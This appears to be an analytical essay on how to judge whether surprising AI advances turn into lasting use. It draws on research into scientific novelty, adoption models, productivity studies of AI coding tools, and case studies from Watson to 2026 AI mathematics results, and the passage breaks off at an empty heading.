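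A slump would not be a good reason to expect a technology to succeed, even if many successful technologies went through one. Suppose 50 technologies out of 100 lose most of their early attention and 20 of those recover, while only five of the other 50 come into wide use. Then 80 percent of the successes went through a slump, but a technology in a slump has only a 40 percent chance of recovering. Someone who learned about technology from success stories would be likely to mistake the first figure for the second.

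### Unusual papers and patents

Researchers usually judge how unusual a paper is by what it combines. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) examined about 1.06 million research articles from 2001. It classed an article as novel if its references included a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11 percent of the articles had such a pair. It classed articles in the top 1 percent of their field by this measure as highly novel.

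Highly novel papers had 40 percent higher odds of being among the most-cited 1 percent in their field over the next 14 years, which means that only about 14 in 1,000 reached that group instead of 10. Their citation counts were also 15 percent more spread out, which is why Wang and colleagues describe such research as riskier.

For the first three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be top-cited, and only from the fourth year did they become more likely. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to do the same. Novel papers also appeared in less influential journals, and much of their eventual recognition came from other fields. A committee that counted citations after two or three years would therefore have rated highly novel papers below others, even though they were more likely to be top-cited over 14 years.

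In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) found a much larger effect. They analyzed nearly 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. For each year, a statistical model used earlier work to predict which topics researchers would combine and which journals they would cite together. In biomedicine, the model gave a real paper's combination of topics a higher probability than a random combination 98 percent of the time. Shi and Evans then scored each paper by how improbable it was under the model, the same idea as measuring a forecaster's surprise in bits.

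A paper counted as a hit if it was among the most-cited 10 percent from its year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising topics were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits. Those with the most surprising mix of journals were four times as likely, and those surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, with nearly half of them becoming hits. The most surprising patents were only twice as likely as average to be hits.

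Converting these results to odds makes them easier to use in a forecast:

| Type of work | Definition of a hit | Usual chance | Chance for unusual work | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly novel papers (Wang and colleagues) | Top 1% | 1% | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| Most surprising biomedical papers (Shi and Evans) | Top 10% | 10% | Nearly 50% | About 9 |
| Most surprising patents (Shi and Evans) | Top 10% | 10% | 20% | About 2.3 |

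The last column can be read as a likelihood ratio. For example, the most surprising biomedical papers are about nine times as common among hits as among other papers.

A likely reason for the gap between 1.4 and 9 is that Shi and Evans scored a paper's whole combination of topics and journals, while Wang and colleagues looked only for new pairs. Wang and colleagues also compared papers with similar numbers of authors and references, which removes some of the other reasons a paper might attract citations. The different definitions of a hit don't explain the gap, because Shi and Evans found even stronger effects for the top 1 percent. Applying the larger estimate to a new field would be unwise when the two are this far apart.

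Both figures may also overstate how well unusual ideas do, because they include only published or patented work. Many unusual projects fail before that point, and reviewers may hold unusual papers to a higher standard. The unusual work that gets published or patented would then be better than the typical unusual idea.

Recognition also depends on who is judging. Papers that won Nobel Prizes had surprising topics, but the mix of journals they cited was less surprising than average. Shi and Evans think this is because each discipline gives its own awards and undervalues work that crosses its boundaries. They found the largest benefits when researchers took their methods to a distant field, and papers published furthest from their authors' usual fields were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits.

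### Papers noticed late

Some papers wait much longer than four years. Researchers call a paper a sleeping beauty if hardly anyone cites it for a long time and then many people suddenly do. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this in 22 million papers from more than a century. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year, and added up how far it fell below the line:

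*B* = sum over years of (ℓ*ₜ* − *cₜ*) / max(1, *cₜ*)

Here *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t* and ℓ*ₜ* is the height of the line. A paper whose citations grow steadily scores zero. One that goes uncited for ten years and then peaks at 20 citations a year scores 90, and one that reaches the same peak after 20 uncited years scores 190.

Ke and colleagues found no natural dividing line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many papers became highly influential more than 50 years after publication, often in a different discipline. A 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson went largely unnoticed for more than a century.

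Late recognition is still unlikely for any particular paper. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance at about one in 1,000 for papers with few or no citations in their first five years. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) uses a stricter definition and finds that only 52 of 989,205 physics papers with no citations in their first five years averaged at least five a year over the next two, or about one in 19,000. So a slow start doesn't rule out later influence, but it isn't a sign of importance.

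### When later influence is part of the definition

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, used the wording of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010 to identify breakthroughs. They scored each patent by

importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

and called the top 10 percent breakthroughs. An 1846 sewing machine patent by Elias Howe Jr. shows the idea. It closely resembled none of the patents from the previous five years but 16 from the next five. A randomly chosen patent for a petroleum lamp cover resembled seven earlier ones and five later ones.

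We can't use these breakthroughs to test whether novelty leads to influence, because a patent has to resemble later ones to score well. The method is better for finding important inventions in hindsight. Kelly and colleagues checked it on about 250 historically significant patents, which ranked on average above 74 percent of all patents. But it put pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom 20 percent. It may also miss inventions that took a long time to have an effect, because comparing patents over longer periods would require too much computation. Newer methods might do better, since *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) reports that modern language models match people's judgments of patent similarity much more closely than word counts do.

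### Judging a new AI capability

If five million people try a new AI tool in its first week, the studies of names and brands give a reason to doubt that sign-ups will continue at that rate, especially when people use the tool to show others something about themselves. The studies don't give a probability that the tool will still be in use in five years. To estimate that, it would be more useful to know how many of the first week's users come back and whether later users return as often. If new users are the most likely to quit, the total number of users will look most encouraging just before many of them leave.

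The research on novelty is more relevant to an AI method or discovery than to a product's popularity. A model that scores 20 points higher than forecasters expected on a mathematics benchmark surprises them, but its design may be entirely familiar. A language model solving a chemistry problem with a technique from linguistics is closer to the kind of surprise Shi and Evans measured. ChatGPT would probably have scored low for novelty, since OpenAI trained it with much the same methods as an earlier model, yet people kept using it.

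Citations are also an indirect measure of practical value. Researchers may cite a method for decades that no business uses, and a company may keep its most useful method secret. AI researchers publish so quickly that three years may be long enough for them to recognize an unusual idea, though none of these studies tested that. Meanwhile, a forecaster can check whether people in distant fields have begun to use such an idea. Highly novel papers drew a larger share of their citations from other fields than equally cited ordinary papers did, so counting only users within AI research could miss much of their influence.

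## How a new capability turns into widespread use

People can start using a new AI capability within weeks, but its economic effect may take decades to appear. Before a company benefits, it has to trust the AI, afford it, connect it to other systems and reorganize work around it. In some fields, the company also needs a regulator's permission. A sudden improvement in AI may remove one of these obstacles and leave the rest in place.

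### From a demonstration to an economic effect

Suppose a model processes 95 percent of a company's invoices correctly, but nobody knows which 5 percent are wrong. A clerk who takes five minutes per invoice needs 500 minutes to process a hundred by hand. Checking each of the model's results for two minutes and redoing the five bad ones takes 225 minutes, less than half as long. If each check takes four minutes, the job takes 425 minutes, a saving of only 15 percent. Raising the model's accuracy to 99 percent would then increase the saving to just 19 percent. The company would save much more time if it trusted the model enough to stop checking every invoice.

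That trust can take a long time to earn in fields where mistakes are dangerous. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI use in such fields lags decades behind invention. One example is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms.

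Cost usually causes a shorter delay, because users can switch to cheaper models. Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by the spring, according to Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?*. Its chief executive then moved much of the company's AI use to cheaper models and kept the best ones for special cases, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. The same article describes research on legal work in which cheap agents that occasionally got advice from a leading model did better at much lower cost.

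Connecting the AI to a company's records can also be quick if the software follows a common standard. Changing the rest of the work is much harder. If a company processes invoices in seconds but still approves payments once a week, it will pay its suppliers hardly any sooner.

In a 2026 survey of 300 drug industry leaders, 54 percent saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents, but only 1 percent saw it doing so in the laboratory, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. Even for documents, companies strictly require a person to review AI's work before it goes to a regulator. Reorganization, regulation, or the need to prove safety can therefore delay widespread use of a sudden new capability for years, even if it is already cheap and easy to install.

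### The Bass model

The marketing researcher Frank Bass published a standard model of adoption in 1969. In its year-by-year form,

new adopters = (*p* + *q* × *A*/*M*) × (*M* − *A*)

Here *M* is the number of people who will eventually adopt, and *A* is the number who already have. The chance that someone adopts independently in a given year is *p*, and *q* measures how much other people's adoption raises that chance. Growth starts slowly because there are few adopters to imitate and slows again when few people are left to adopt, so the total follows an S-shaped curve.

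Suppose 30 percent of companies will eventually adopt an AI tool, with *p* = 1/30 and *q* = 0.50. In the first year, 1 percent of all companies adopt it. In the second, the chance that each remaining eventual adopter does so rises to 1/30 + 0.50 × 1/30, or 5 percent. These remaining adopters make up 29 percent of all companies, so another 1.45 percent of all companies adopt the tool that year. The table compares this tool with one that 90 percent of companies will eventually adopt, with *p* = 1/90 and *q* = 0.45.

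| Year | Adoption if the final level is 30% | Adoption if the final level is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 27.8% | 52.6% |
| 15 | 29.9% | 86.1% |

No realistic survey could tell these two tools apart during the first five years. The difference becomes obvious once adoption of the first tool starts to slow, but by then almost two thirds of its eventual adopters already have it. Until then, a forecaster would learn more about the final level of adoption by asking how many companies have work that the tool can do reliably and cheaply enough.

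The model also assumes that *M* stays fixed and that nobody stops using the technology once they adopt it. Neither assumption fits AI very well. A better AI system may be useful to companies that had no use for the old one, and a company that tried AI last year may since have given it up.

### Factories, countries and the productivity J-curve

The economic historian Paul David described how slowly factories adopted electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half roughly twenty years later.

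In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners at first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Much of this made sense only in a new factory, and an owner whose steam-powered factory still worked had little reason to tear it down. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors for individual machines.

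Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied the spread of 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag was shorter for newer technologies. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, cite this work as evidence that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to reshape an economy.

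The 45 years measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, and chatbots reached most countries almost immediately. But early arrival doesn't guarantee heavy use. Later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted technologies but had fallen further behind in how intensively they used them.

Reorganization can also make a useful technology look harmful at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) called this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company has 100 workers who make 100 units a day. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work for AI, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent, because official statistics mostly don't count the redesign as output. When the redesign is finished, the ten return to production, and the 100 workers now make 115 units a day. Measured productivity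 jumps by 28 percent, though the company is only 15 percent more productive than when it started.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting such hidden investment in computers and software would have raised measured US productivity by 15.9 percent in 2017. Weak productivity figures are therefore compatible with a large later gain, but also with companies wasting their money, so a dip isn't evidence that a rise will follow.

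### How much people use AI at work

AI use looks much more widespread when we count the businesses that use it than when we count the work hours it assists. According to Thoughtworks, more than half of businesses in an index kept by Ramp, a corporate card company, were using AI by the spring of 2026. But Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of businesses, and the index counts a company as an adopter if it has even one paid subscription. At the end of 2025, generative AI assisted only about 6 percent of US work hours.

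AI use is far more common in some occupations than in others. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day. Surveys of software developers give figures above 70 percent.

People may misreport how much they use AI, so *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) measured its use from the code itself. The researchers trained a program to recognize AI-written Python functions, then applied it to more than 30 million sets of code changes by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States but increased developers' output by only 3.6 percent.

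Controlled experiments usually find larger productivity gains. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* lists increases of about 14 percent in customer service and 26 percent in three programming trials, mostly with older models. It adds that many companies don't measure office workers' productivity, so some gains may go unnoticed.

### More code, but less growth in finished software

Software is a good place to study what happens after a task gets faster, because programmers record each stage of their work. They save changes as a commit, then open a pull request to propose adding them to the project. After colleagues review and merge enough changes, the team packages them as a release.

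*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through these stages. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

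| Measure of output | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Someone who counted commits would report a 180 percent gain, and someone who counted releases would report 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for people who review it. If we give code *C* and review *R* equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start, this implies

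output = (½*C*^(−3) + ½*R*^(−3))^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and adding still more code barely helps. With ten times as much code and 20 percent more review capacity, output is 51 percent higher than at the start. Once code is plentiful, a modest increase in review capacity raises output more than another large increase in code.

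More releases don't necessarily mean more use. Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps had grown but their total use in the first three months after release hadn't. A rising share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

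Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analyzed records from more than 700 companies between 2021 and March 2026. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that after companies adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, but the rate at which they finished features showed no statistically significant change. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections almost doubled. The average wait between submitting a change and merging it grew from 7 days to 10.5, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

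### One company's attempt to double its output

A company that tries hard enough can get much larger gains than these. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

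The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. About 12 percent came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest came with continued use. But developers chose how much to use AI, so some may have used it more because they were already getting more done. Two alternative methods gave gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero. These methods treat the company's rapid growth in early 2026 as an effect of the time period rather than of AI, which probably understates an effect that grows with use.

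The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed didn't rise. But the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Adopting AI also raised output more in newer repositories (collections of code). The increase was 44 percent in those created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. Electric motors were similarly most useful in factories built for them. But the newer code also used more modern technology, so its age may not be the reason for the larger gains.

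He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper limit than an industry average, because the company gave developers unlimited access to AI tools. Their results don't conflict with the results on releases, because the developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied also more than doubled their pull requests, but their releases rose by only 30 percent. He and colleagues had no data on whether customers used or paid for the extra software.

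### Bottlenecks in science

Many scientists describe a similar problem. In a survey of 637 scientists by Codreanu and colleagues, respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of this time on more research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44 percent of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. Among scientists who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. Checking is easier in mathematics, where formal rules determine whether a proof is correct, than in biology, where someone may have to make a protein and test it in a living system.

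The scientists estimated these figures themselves. They came from online panels, which may attract heavy AI users. Most of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI. The reported backlog is more convincing than the hours saved because Google has little reason to exaggerate it.

### What sets the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organizations will determine how fast society changes. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. Making discovery ten times faster would cut the total from 12 years to 8.4.

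They don't see this as a reason to dismiss AI. After identifying the bottleneck, they ask whether regulators and companies can remove it, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations. If regulators and companies could also halve the length of trials, the drug would take 4.4 years. On this view, a forecaster should watch for changes in rules and procedures as closely as for better models.

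Others argue that history is a poor guide because no earlier technology could help install itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay. The journalist Derek Thompson describes a broader group who expect AI to write its own code and start a cycle of self-improvement. If years of progress took only months, AI could quickly become reliable and cheap enough for jobs it can't do now.

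AI that could start a job like a new employee might shorten the delay further. Companies already know how to give new employees an account, explain the job and answer questions. An AI that could learn a job this way would need little special software, and it could do much of the reorganizing too. It could review code as well as write it, which would remove the limit in the example above. New companies could organize themselves around such workers from the start. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, past leaps in productivity came more from new companies and processes than from old companies that added a technology to their existing work.

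Current evidence gives this argument some support. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research suggests that the first part is plausible. At the company that doubled its pull requests, AI took over much of the reviewing within a year. Across the companies in Chen and Stratton's data, 80 percent had some form of AI review by March 2026, but AI wrote only 23 percent of the comments. Kapoor and colleagues also report that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers that leading AI agents had produced in a test of open-ended research, which suggests that AI's work still needs too much checking for it to be a ready worker.

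AI forecasting experts and superforecasters disagree even about what would follow if AI progress accelerated. Soon after the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight of these experts and ten superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. When asked to assume that AI could outperform people on month-long research projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5 and 18 percent. But they still disagreed widely about whether such an acceleration would have extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year.

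The sample was tiny, but the much larger survey of economic forecasts by Karger and colleagues, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. Its experts disagreed about long-term economic outcomes mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. The average economist gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, yet most forecast an economy close to its historical trend, partly because adoption takes time. Another surprising benchmark score would therefore do little to resolve the disagreement.

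A short delay is most plausible for work that people do entirely on computers and can check easily. It is much less plausible for clinical trials, where even a perfect researcher may have to wait months or years to see how patients respond.

### Signs that use will last

Retention, the share of users who keep coming back, is more informative once it has stopped falling. Suppose two tools each keep 40 percent of their new users after one month. If one still has 38 percent after six months and the other has 10 percent, only the first has proved to be of lasting use.

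Some evidence suggests that AI tools become more valuable the longer people use them. In the study by He and colleagues, developers' output was 1.5 times its earlier level after three months of AI use and about double the earlier level after nine. But the company they studied retired Cursor, one of its two main coding tools, in February 2026, after most developers had moved to Anthropic's Claude Code. Cursor's retention there fell to zero while the use of AI for coding kept growing. An investor in Cursor should therefore see the switch as a loss, while a forecaster of AI coding should see it as part of continued growth.

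Continued use of a tool is also weaker evidence of its value when employees have no choice. He et al. note that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

Repeat payment is better evidence in such cases, because the employer has to decide that the tools are worth the money. The company He and colleagues studied increased its spending on Claude Code about twentyfold after seeing the results, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7 times in that period, so the AI cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, $856 adds less than 6 percent, which even a small gain in useful output would justify.

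A drop in spending is harder to interpret. When Uber moved to cheaper models, its AI bill could have fallen without its employees using AI any less. Forecasters should track use as well as spending, and investors should ask which suppliers are losing business.

Spending on reorganization suggests a longer commitment to AI than buying a subscription does, since a company can cancel a subscription much more easily than it can retrain its staff. Research shows that the large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where companies also changed how they worked, taught new skills and let more people make decisions. Infobae reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, the share of employees who review code grew by 14 percent after companies adopted AI agents. That shows companies adapting to AI, though they may only have been coping with a large amount of code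 that needed correcting.

None of these studies followed companies long enough to test whether those that reorganize for AI keep using it. If a company dismantled its old way of working, as factory owners did when they took down the overhead shafts, that would be a more convincing sign of lasting use than extra reviewers, because going back would be expensive.

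## How commentators and investors first judged AI surprises, and what followed

Commentators and investors usually judge a new AI system within days, but retention and repeat payments take months to measure. Of the six cases that follow, two faded, three lasted, and one is too recent to classify. The cases can show which reasons for first judgments were weak, but not how often first judgments are right, because a different six would give different counts.

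### Watson and AlphaFold 2

In February 2011 IBM's question-answering computer, Watson, beat two of the greatest champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One of them, Ken Jennings, wrote in Slate that he and Brad Rutter were the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to a new generation of thinking machines, and that others would surely follow. The philosopher John Searle argued in the Wall Street Journal that Watson hadn't understood the questions and didn't know it had won. The day after the last broadcast, IBM announced a partnership with the software company Nuance to apply Watson to medicine, and said it expected the first products in 18 to 24 months.

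Doctors found much less use for Watson than IBM had hoped. University of Texas auditors reported that MD Anderson Cancer Center had spent about $62 million on a Watson project that never reached routine use with patients. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

Jennings wrongly treated the quiz as typical knowledge work. IBM's researchers had found that about 95 percent of *Jeopardy!* answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, so Watson could search for a title that fitted the clue. A doctor choosing a cancer treatment has no such list, and sometimes nobody knows the right answer. Searle was more skeptical, but his argument gave no reason to expect the failure either, because it applies equally to a program that gives excellent medical advice without understanding it.

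AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, became public in November 2020 through CASP, a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The organizers compare the predictions with laboratory measurements not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score of about 90 is roughly as accurate as a laboratory measurement. The biologist Andrei Lupas, who helped assess the entries, told Nature that it would change medicine, research and bioengineering. AlphaFold 2 had already helped his laboratory find a protein structure it had sought for a decade. Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, objected that the predictions weren't yet accurate enough for designing drugs and that DeepMind hadn't published the details of its method.

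DeepMind published the method in July 2021 and released more than 200 million predicted structures a year later. In 2024 two of its researchers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Curry's objection was reasonable but concerned one demanding use, and biologists had many others. Lupas also had better evidence than Jennings, because he had seen the system solve a problem from his own research rather than one chosen for a demonstration.

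### DeepSeek R1 and Nvidia's shares

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, and let anyone download it. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training leading models, lost 17 percent of its market value in a day. The drop of nearly $600 billion was the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then. Investors had focused on DeepSeek's estimate that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost $5.6 million. They reasoned that if a leading model cost so little, AI companies would need far fewer chips.

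The estimate excluded earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had already published it in late December, but by the day of the fall, its app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart and far more people were paying attention. In this respect, the fall was a reaction to publicity rather than new information.

Commentators disagreed about what cheaper AI would mean. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that use would soar as AI became more efficient. He cited the Jevons paradox, based on a nineteenth-century economist's observation that better steam engines had increased the demand for coal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, and that companies would spend any savings on training better models.

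Nadella's argument depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. If a task needs a tenth as much computation, total demand for chips rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks. The investors who sold Nvidia shares were implicitly betting on a weaker response, though few could have had data on it.

Nvidia's shares rose 9 percent the next day but were still almost 10 percent below their earlier price. They fell again that spring when investors worried about US tariffs, then closed at a record in late June. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Investors who sold on the day of the fall because they expected chip demand to collapse were wrong, at least over that period. But the recovery doesn't show that Nadella was right, because companies were also buying chips to train larger models, as Amodei had expected.

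R1's approach outlasted the panic. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* in October 2025 that developers were using reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in all major general-purpose models. In January, reasoning models had been a recent development with uncertain implications, but by October millions of people used them daily without finding them remarkable. Bengio and colleagues expected other new abilities to attract attention at first and then be taken for granted too.

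### The Sora video app

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. Users needed an invitation, but the app passed a million downloads in less than five days, faster than ChatGPT's app had. Sam Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI felt this was the "ChatGPT for creativity" moment, and that the app felt fun and new. The technology analyst Ben Thompson thought Sora might threaten Meta because it let people who had only watched videos start making them.

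Appfigures, which tracks app stores, estimated that Sora's downloads fell 32 percent in December and another 45 percent in January, to 63 percent below November's level. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it would close the app. The novelty Altman described was bound to wear off. Thompson's reason was better because he identified something people might keep wanting to do, but he didn't show that many of them would want to do it every week.

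### Coding agents in the winter of 2025 to 2026

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, changed his mind about coding agents within about ten weeks. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called much of their output slop and said it would take about a decade to make agents that could work like an employee. Coding agents had been little help with a small language-model project he was writing, because its code was too unlike the code they were trained on. In late December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He described an "alien tool" and a "magnitude 9 earthquake" shaking the profession, as quoted by Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. A month later Karpathy said agents had gone from writing about 20 percent of his code in November to about 80 percent in December.

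These statements conflict less than they seem to, because in October he was estimating when agents could do an employee's whole job, and in December he was describing how programmers wrote code. Someone could believe both that programming had changed suddenly and that general-purpose AI employees were still years away.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, took longer to be convinced. According to Twyman, he looked at the data in early 2026 and concluded that AI was in a slump, then publicly admitted his mistake. He came to see Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November, as the key breakthrough, and said that tens of thousands of programmers had insisted over December that agents "were really good now". He also cited Anthropic's revenue and METR's time horizon, which he said was now doubling every four months instead of every seven. Over two years, doubling every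 four months produces a 64-fold increase, compared with about elevenfold at the slower rate.

Karpathy judged from his own work, while Wiblin relied on figures that took longer to reflect the change. Direct experience reveals a change sooner, but it can mislead because one programmer's projects may suit agents unusually well. Later figures supported Karpathy's new view about writing code but showed a smaller increase in finished software. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, pull requests more than doubled while releases rose by 30 percent.

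Programmers were also using AI widely before that winter. Bengio and colleagues had reported in October that more than half of the professional developers surveyed by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used AI tools regularly. The larger change that winter was in how much work programmers were willing to leave to the tools.

### From a false claim to hundreds of proofs

In October 2025, a year before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the problems, quickly corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had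 missed. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought AI would be most useful in the near term for saving time on tasks such as literature searches.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the mistake as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was getting "ever fuzzier". Bloom's correction was right, but Olson's conclusion didn't follow from it. A false announcement is evidence that a company is careless, but it is little evidence of how good the company's next model will be.

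In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Experts' first judgments were restrained. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, as saying the model hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. Bloom said people still played a vital role in digesting and improving the proof.

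In August an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture says, roughly, that prime numbers are spread along the number line as evenly as possible. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Three months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, had proved the hypothesis.

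The August judgment may still have been right about that paper. Alpöge's timeline starts with a different result, which OpenAI announced on October 6, and ends on November 16. But readers who concluded from the judgment that the proof was far away would have been badly misled, because it covered only one route to the solution.

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on September 8. The model took 88 hours, according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. Much of the early discussion was about who deserved credit. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raised the question of whether researchers could safely use the leading companies' tools for unpublished work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related results, and Buckmaster alleged that Bubeck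 had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a coauthor. Bubeck called the allegations false.

On October 6, OpenAI released 719 papers with solutions to at least 372 more open problems. By then, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, had signed a statement warning about solutions that nobody understands, and more than 8,000 researchers later endorsed it. According to Mint, they worry that mathematicians, who often invent their most useful tools while struggling with a problem, may invent fewer of them if they are simply given the answer.

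In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes one such paper, which gave a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI, with irrelevant citations and a strange recursive construction at its center. But she could also imagine a wonderful future for mathematicians, with AI helping to check and carry out their creative ideas.

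### Two results with opposite effects

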